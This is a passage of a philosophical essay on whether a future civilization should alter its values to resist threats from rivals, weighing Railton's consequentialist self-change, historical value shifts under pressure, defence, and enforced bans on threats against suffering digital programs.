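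Whatever makes the change convincing also makes it hard to correct. MacAskill argues for a long reflection on the grounds that 10,000 years is a small part of a future that could last for billions. By the same arithmetic, if a civilization lasts a billion years, a mistake it corrects after 10,000 years affects one part in 100,000 of its history, while a mistake it has made impossible to correct affects all of it.

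Some permanence may be necessary for reflection. *Viatopia* suggests that a good intermediate society should keep many futures possible but be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its arrangements. A constitution that protects free debate is hard to change, but it leaves people free to change their minds about almost everything else. A permanent indifference to some kind of suffering, however, settles one of the questions that people were supposed to debate.

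A refusal policy also has to be difficult to revoke. But a civilization that follows one still minds the harm, so if the policy turns out to be a mistake, it will want a way out. After a successful change of values, it would see nothing wrong, so it would have no motive to change back even if it had left itself a way to do so.

### When good agents change themselves

A civilization may still sometimes be right to change its values because of the effects. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton defends people who do something similar. Railton is a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by how good their results are, and so is his character Juan. When Juan's wife Linda seems unhappy, he spends money on an extra trip to see her, although a charity could have used the money to dig a well. The trip may have had a worse result than the well, but Juan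 could hardly be a loving husband if he weighed every visit against charity, and people who love each other may do more good over their lifetimes. Railton thinks a consequentialist can therefore have good reason to be like Juan.

Railton goes further by imagining a demon who inflicts terrible punishments on humanity to the extent that people fail to follow Kantian morality, which requires obeying certain principles whatever the results. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. Parfit likewise accepts that a moral theory can require its followers to acquire dispositions that sometimes lead them to act wrongly by its own standards. Kavka similarly argues for corrupting oneself to prevent a nuclear attack.

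These arguments are compatible with the point about the wrong kind of reason. Railton doesn't think the demon would make Kantian morality true. The consequentialists would give up their theory because doing so would be right by the theory's own standard.

Juan's disposition also has a safeguard that a credible change of values lacks. Railton stipulates that Juan would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible, so his love stays subject to his other values. A rival would look for this kind of exception in a civilization that claimed not to care. People who had erased their consequentialism to satisfy the demon would have lost the safeguard, and would remain Kantians even if the demon died the next day.

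Railton's consequentialists also know what they are trying to achieve, while a civilization still working out its values doesn't. It would be using provisional values to decide which possible future values to remove, and it might remove one it would later have thought the most important.

### Values that conflict has already shaped

Reflection free from all outside pressure has probably never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under intense pressure from the federal government, after its president reported a conveniently timed revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Britain pressed other countries to abolish slavery, conquerors converted whole populations to new religions, and Germany and Japan became democracies after losing World War II. A civilization that rejected all influence from adversaries on its values would have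 to give up many of the values it already holds.

The origin of a value therefore can't settle whether people should keep it, and neither can their approval today. Carlsmith notes that someone who brainwashed a person into caring only about paperclips could easily make that person approve of the brainwashing too.

A more useful question is whether there would be a good reason for the change without the pressure. There were strong arguments against slavery that had nothing to do with the British navy, so a country that freed its slaves only because it feared Britain could later see that they had always been entitled to freedom. If a civilization stopped caring about certain programs because a rival could easily make them suffer, it is harder to see what its descendants could learn that would justify the change. They might discover that the programs felt nothing, but the civilization could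 have discovered that without the threats.

Resisting all influence could also lead to large losses. Suppose one tenth of what a civilization values depends on a single concern, and it will eventually lose half its resources to threats that exploit this concern. Dropping the concern might preserve 90% of the value the civilization could have achieved, while keeping it might preserve only about half. This comparison assumes that the beings the civilization stops caring about merely miss out on something good. If rivals or careless companies then make them suffer, the loss could be much larger than a tenth.

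A civilization that loses too much may not get to finish its reflection either. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith lists adequate reflection among the things that intense competition might eliminate. He imagines "locust-like" rivals that care only about consuming resources quickly and might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy for something would do this. A commenter adds that a race to launch space probes could disadvantage anyone who wanted to think first. A civilization that kept its reflection free of outside influence but lost everything would leave the future to rivals that had reflected less.

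### Defence and delegation

The argument from lost resources justifies changing values only if nothing less drastic would work. A civilization can give its delegates a surrogate goal without adopting the goal itself, or it can adopt a policy of refusing to give in to threats. If these measures protect it, it doesn't need to decide that anything matters less. Both can fail in practice, and under a refusal policy others still suffer whenever a threatener carries out a threat.

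Ordinary defence makes threats harder to carry out without changing anyone's values. How well it would work between civilizations depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in most respects at around 80%. That advantage would help a civilization protect its own cities and planets, but it would also help a rival keep inspectors out of territory where it was running programs that suffered. If a rival threatens to create something the target disvalues, and can do so with few resources on its own territory, strong defences might protect the rival better than the target.

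### Banning threats

An enforced ban would avoid this difficulty if every party accepted inspections in advance. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts so secure that the parties would no longer need to trust each other. Even so, they doubt that a ban on threats would be both acceptable to everyone and stable.

The standard example shows why agreement might be difficult. If the target yields half the time, each threat gives the threatener an average of $250 and costs the target $5,500. Both would therefore be better off if the target paid the threatener $1,000 to accept a permanent ban. But if others expected similar payments, they would have a reason to build their own buttons.

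It would be better to agree on the ban before anyone had a button. Suppose two parties each think they are equally likely to end up as threatener or target. Without a ban, each expects to lose an average of $2,625 per threat, so both should be willing to sign without payment. This argument fails if their values are very different. A rival that cares only about paperclips knows that it will have far fewer weaknesses to exploit than a civilization that cares about animals, people and digital minds. It can expect to make most of the threats, so it would want something in return for giving them up.

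Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the result of bargaining depends on what happens if negotiations fail, how power is distributed, and when the bargaining takes place. A rival that had already developed a way to cause suffering using few resources could demand much more in return for accepting a ban than one that had not. This is a reason to seek a ban early, possibly long before a civilization has worked out its values.

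The parties would also have to define what they were banning. They could forbid the harm itself, which would avoid arguments about what counts as a threat. A law against running programs that suffer would apply equally to an extortionist, a sadist and a careless company, so inspectors wouldn't need to know why someone was running the programs or what that person would otherwise have done. Such a law would restrict more activities than a ban on threats, and a rival with its own uses for the programs would demand more in exchange for agreeing to it. A majority with the power to enforce the law might also go on to ban other things it cared little about. Moorhouse and MacAskill list this as one way that majority rule could prevent what a minority values most.

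Stability is a separate problem. A party that signed when it was weak might become strong enough to ignore the inspectors, and a treaty could not easily bind groups that had left for distant galaxies before anyone signed it. Enforcement would have to keep working despite both problems for as long as the harm took few resources to cause.

Any early ban would face Stocker's objection, because people would have to decide which programs to protect before they knew which ones can suffer. They could start with a broad list and remove programs as they learned more. If a program turned out to feel nothing, they would have given up some useful computing in the meantime.
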